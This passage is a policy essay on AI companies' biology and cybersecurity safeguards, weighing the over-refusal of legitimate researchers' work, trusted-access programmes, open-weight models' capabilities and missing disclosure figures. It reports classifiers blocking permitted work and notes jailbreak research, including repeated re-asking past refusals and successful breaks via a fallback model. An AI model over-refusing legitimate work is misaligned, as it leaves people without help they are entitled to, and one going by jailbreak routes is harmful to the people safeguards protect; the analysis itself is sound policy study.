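Anthropic also defends the June block by comparing it with a delay, which would have kept Fable from everyone.

The comparison is fair only if delay was the only alternative, but Anthropic could also have had a programme for vetted biologists ready on launch day without reducing the public's access. Anthropic promised at launch that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks, but the programme was still by invitation only in September. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios in June that there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5 in general.

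Vetting takes staff, but in the month before launch Anthropic moved employees from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards. That may have been the right priority, since far more criminals can use a hacking tool than a virus. Still, biologists waited both because precise classifiers are hard to build and because Anthropic had assigned its staff elsewhere.

Deciding which biology questions to allow, and checking that attackers can't exploit the exemptions, probably takes much longer than training a classifier. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier in response to a known attack in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though putting it into use could take days. Such quick retraining can also increase false positives, which in one case rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions.

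The benefit of an early launch also becomes a weaker justification with time. Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5, and dual-use research is still routed to Opus. An early launch can't justify that now, so Anthropic has to rely on the risk of catastrophe. It could reply that it has released two more capable versions since June and that each needed fresh caution. But if every launch justifies a new period of caution, a temporary block can last for years.

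Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, chose a short delay instead. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The *weights* are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify it. Anthropic can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time, but Z.ai can't add a classifier to copies that other people are already running, so it had more reason to wait.

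### How many users the safeguards affect

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected under 5% of sessions, and added that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest. If both statements are right, most people lost nothing, which matters a great deal to the decision to launch.

The apparent size of the problem depends on what the company counts. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 2,000 of them biologists, and everyone has ten sessions a week with 20 requests in each. The safeguard blocks five requests in every biologist's session. For other users, it blocks one request in a random 1% of sessions.

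| What the company counts | Share affected in one week |
|---|---|
| Requests | 0.5% |
| Sessions | 3% |
| Users | 11% |
| Biologists | 100% |

All four figures describe the same safeguard. The share of users who run into at least one block also depends on how long the company counts for. Over four weeks it rises to about 34%, while the other three figures stay the same.

The share of sessions affected can fall without any change for biologists. If the number of other users doubled, it would fall from 3% to 2%, and every biologist would still lose access to the model in every session. A company can use the average to show that a launch is worthwhile for the public, but defending the breadth of the block requires the rate among the people whose work it covers.

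Relative improvements have the same problem. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. If the strength is unchanged, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. But a 55% cut could be a drop from 4% of requests to 1.8% or from 0.4% to 0.18%, so a malware analyst can't tell from the percentage how often she will still be interrupted.

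Safeguards can also hinder people whose work falls outside the blocked subjects. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model does ordinary technical work at a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos, or about one task in 20, because cybersecurity safeguards had intervened in tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

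Critics have mostly complained that safeguards block harmless requests. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes security researchers who found that Fable 5 blocked simple code analysis, which they blamed on filters that react to keywords. Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

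Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* agreed that Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity filters were frustrating, but thought the company was within its rights and intellectually consistent in using them. It considered the hidden limits on AI development much more damaging.

### Letting trusted users through

OpenAI mainly argues that the danger depends on the user as well as the model. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposes giving the public general models with safeguards and giving verified people more access. OpenAI wants to use objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, because it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

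When it works well, this approach reduces both kinds of mistake. In April, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

A programme that verifies thousands of people is large, but it probably covers only a small part of the profession. If a million people do security work and OpenAI verifies 10,000 of them, the other 99% still use the public version. Many of them won't need anything more, but others will fail to meet requirements described earlier, such as belonging to an established organisation.

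OpenAI warns in its April post that it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose prompts it doesn't retain and for those who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing. These two groups could also lose out, even if they are easy to identify. A hospital may refuse to let an outside company store its data for the same reason it wants a good security team, and that caution could limit its access to the models.

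OpenAI applies its principle much less generously in biology, where it describes its approach as conservative and admits only select institutions. A good argument for the difference is that wide access does less for defence in biology. A security team can use a model to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, while a new vaccine takes months at best. OpenAI doesn't make this argument on its page about the programme.

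Trusted access also gives attackers another way to get restricted help. Anthropic's 2025 report judges it unlikely that an attacker would pass the vetting or steal an approved customer's key, because the company vets and monitors those customers. But the risk grows with the number of approved accounts. If each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 1% with 100 accounts and 63% with 10,000. OpenAI can accept that risk for help with analysing malware, but it would be reckless for help with making a pathogen more contagious. The most dangerous abilities therefore need a small programme, even if that is unfair to some qualified people.

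Anthropic now relies on the same argument when it offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply. A broad block on anonymous users is easier to defend when the people it wrongly stops can quickly get an exemption. Exemptions do little for a biologist who can't qualify or who waits two months for a decision.

### Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere

Anthropic accepts that refusing a request prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help from another model. In June it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale's first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The other three are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes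 to use, and how easily someone could find it.

On the first criterion, the bypass that led to the export order would score low, because the weaker models that matched Fable's results included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. (Uplift was never the issue with Google's election block, since voters could use Google Search instead.)

Open-weight models are the most important alternative for an attacker, because their developers can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies. The research group Epoch AI's index of its findings, *Open-weight models*, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3.

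Government testers got similar results for earlier models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

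Safeguards did little to slow these tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

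Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That goes too far, because the average gap hides a large difference between tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
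|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, so after its weights were released, keeping Fable's ban on vulnerability searches would have inconvenienced defenders and barely slowed attackers. Anthropic lifted the ban for source code in September. Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many attack tasks as GLM-5.3, which is a good reason to keep blocking exploits. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's September policy much better than its June policy.

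Open models are also catching up at developing exploits. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. This is easier than starting from nothing, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but it is still a cheap way to attack people who haven't yet received an update.

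If the gap stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will match what Fable 5 could do at launch by about the end of 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the wait could be longer. Either way, a cybersecurity block mostly gives defenders time to fix their systems, and a developer wastes some of that time if the block also stops them. OpenAI argued similarly in February for giving defenders its tools first, because capable open-weight models would soon be widely available.

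Anthropic's claim of unique uplift is harder to test for biology, because AISI measured only cybersecurity and cautions against drawing conclusions about anything else. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on biology tasks too, but Fable 5 is stronger than Opus 4.7. The claim is most credible for the difficult research that Fable still blocks, since a search engine can already answer basic questions such as why giraffes have long necks.

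Some evidence suggests that the safeguards are too weak. By the time Fable 5 launched, AISI had made progress in a brief first round of testing towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. paddo notes that in the attack tests Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model, Opus. If Opus will write the exploit, blocking Fable protects nobody, and Anthropic would do better to strengthen Opus's safeguards than to widen Fable's. A safeguard can therefore be too broad for programmers and still too weak to stop a skilled attacker.

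### What developers publish

Outsiders can't properly test most of these reasons because the companies haven't released the figures needed. The last column of the table below lists what is missing from Anthropic's launch and August posts and from OpenAI's pages on trusted access.

| Figure | What a developer has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped 98.3% of a set of known attacks | The miss rate of the narrower biology classifier |
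| Errors by group | Anthropic's 2025 false-positive rates on graduate biology questions | Rates for working biologists and security staff |
| Appeals | OpenAI's criteria for trusted access | How many applicants it turned down, and how many later succeeded |
| Cost of a false positive | Anthropic's acknowledgement that its blocks frustrate users | How many wrong refusals it would accept to stop one more harmful request |

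Even the published catch rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a practical virology test. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything, because both tests leave out the most dangerous questions. A blocked question in either test might therefore be a success or a false positive. The classifiers blocked 100% of the material from Anthropic's own attack-planning trial, but outsiders can't see those questions.

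Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models private because attackers could use them. The same reason applies to miss rates, but not to the other rows of the table, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a classifier wrongly blocks one in ten of a security analyst's requests, or that OpenAI rejected 40% of its applicants.

Independent testers could fill some of the gap without publishing anything sensitive. CAISI examined Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Testers with that access could report whether a classifier misses closer to 1% or 10% of harmful requests, which would be much more useful than general praise of the safeguards.

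The harm from a false positive is the hardest figure to provide, but a company assumes one whenever it sets a threshold. That figure should include a safety risk that Anthropic identified in 2025. Anthropic thought few people would look for jailbreaks because its classifiers covered only a small number of uses. When a developer blocks most of biology, many more students and scientists have a reason to look for jailbreaks, and a poisoner can use any they find.
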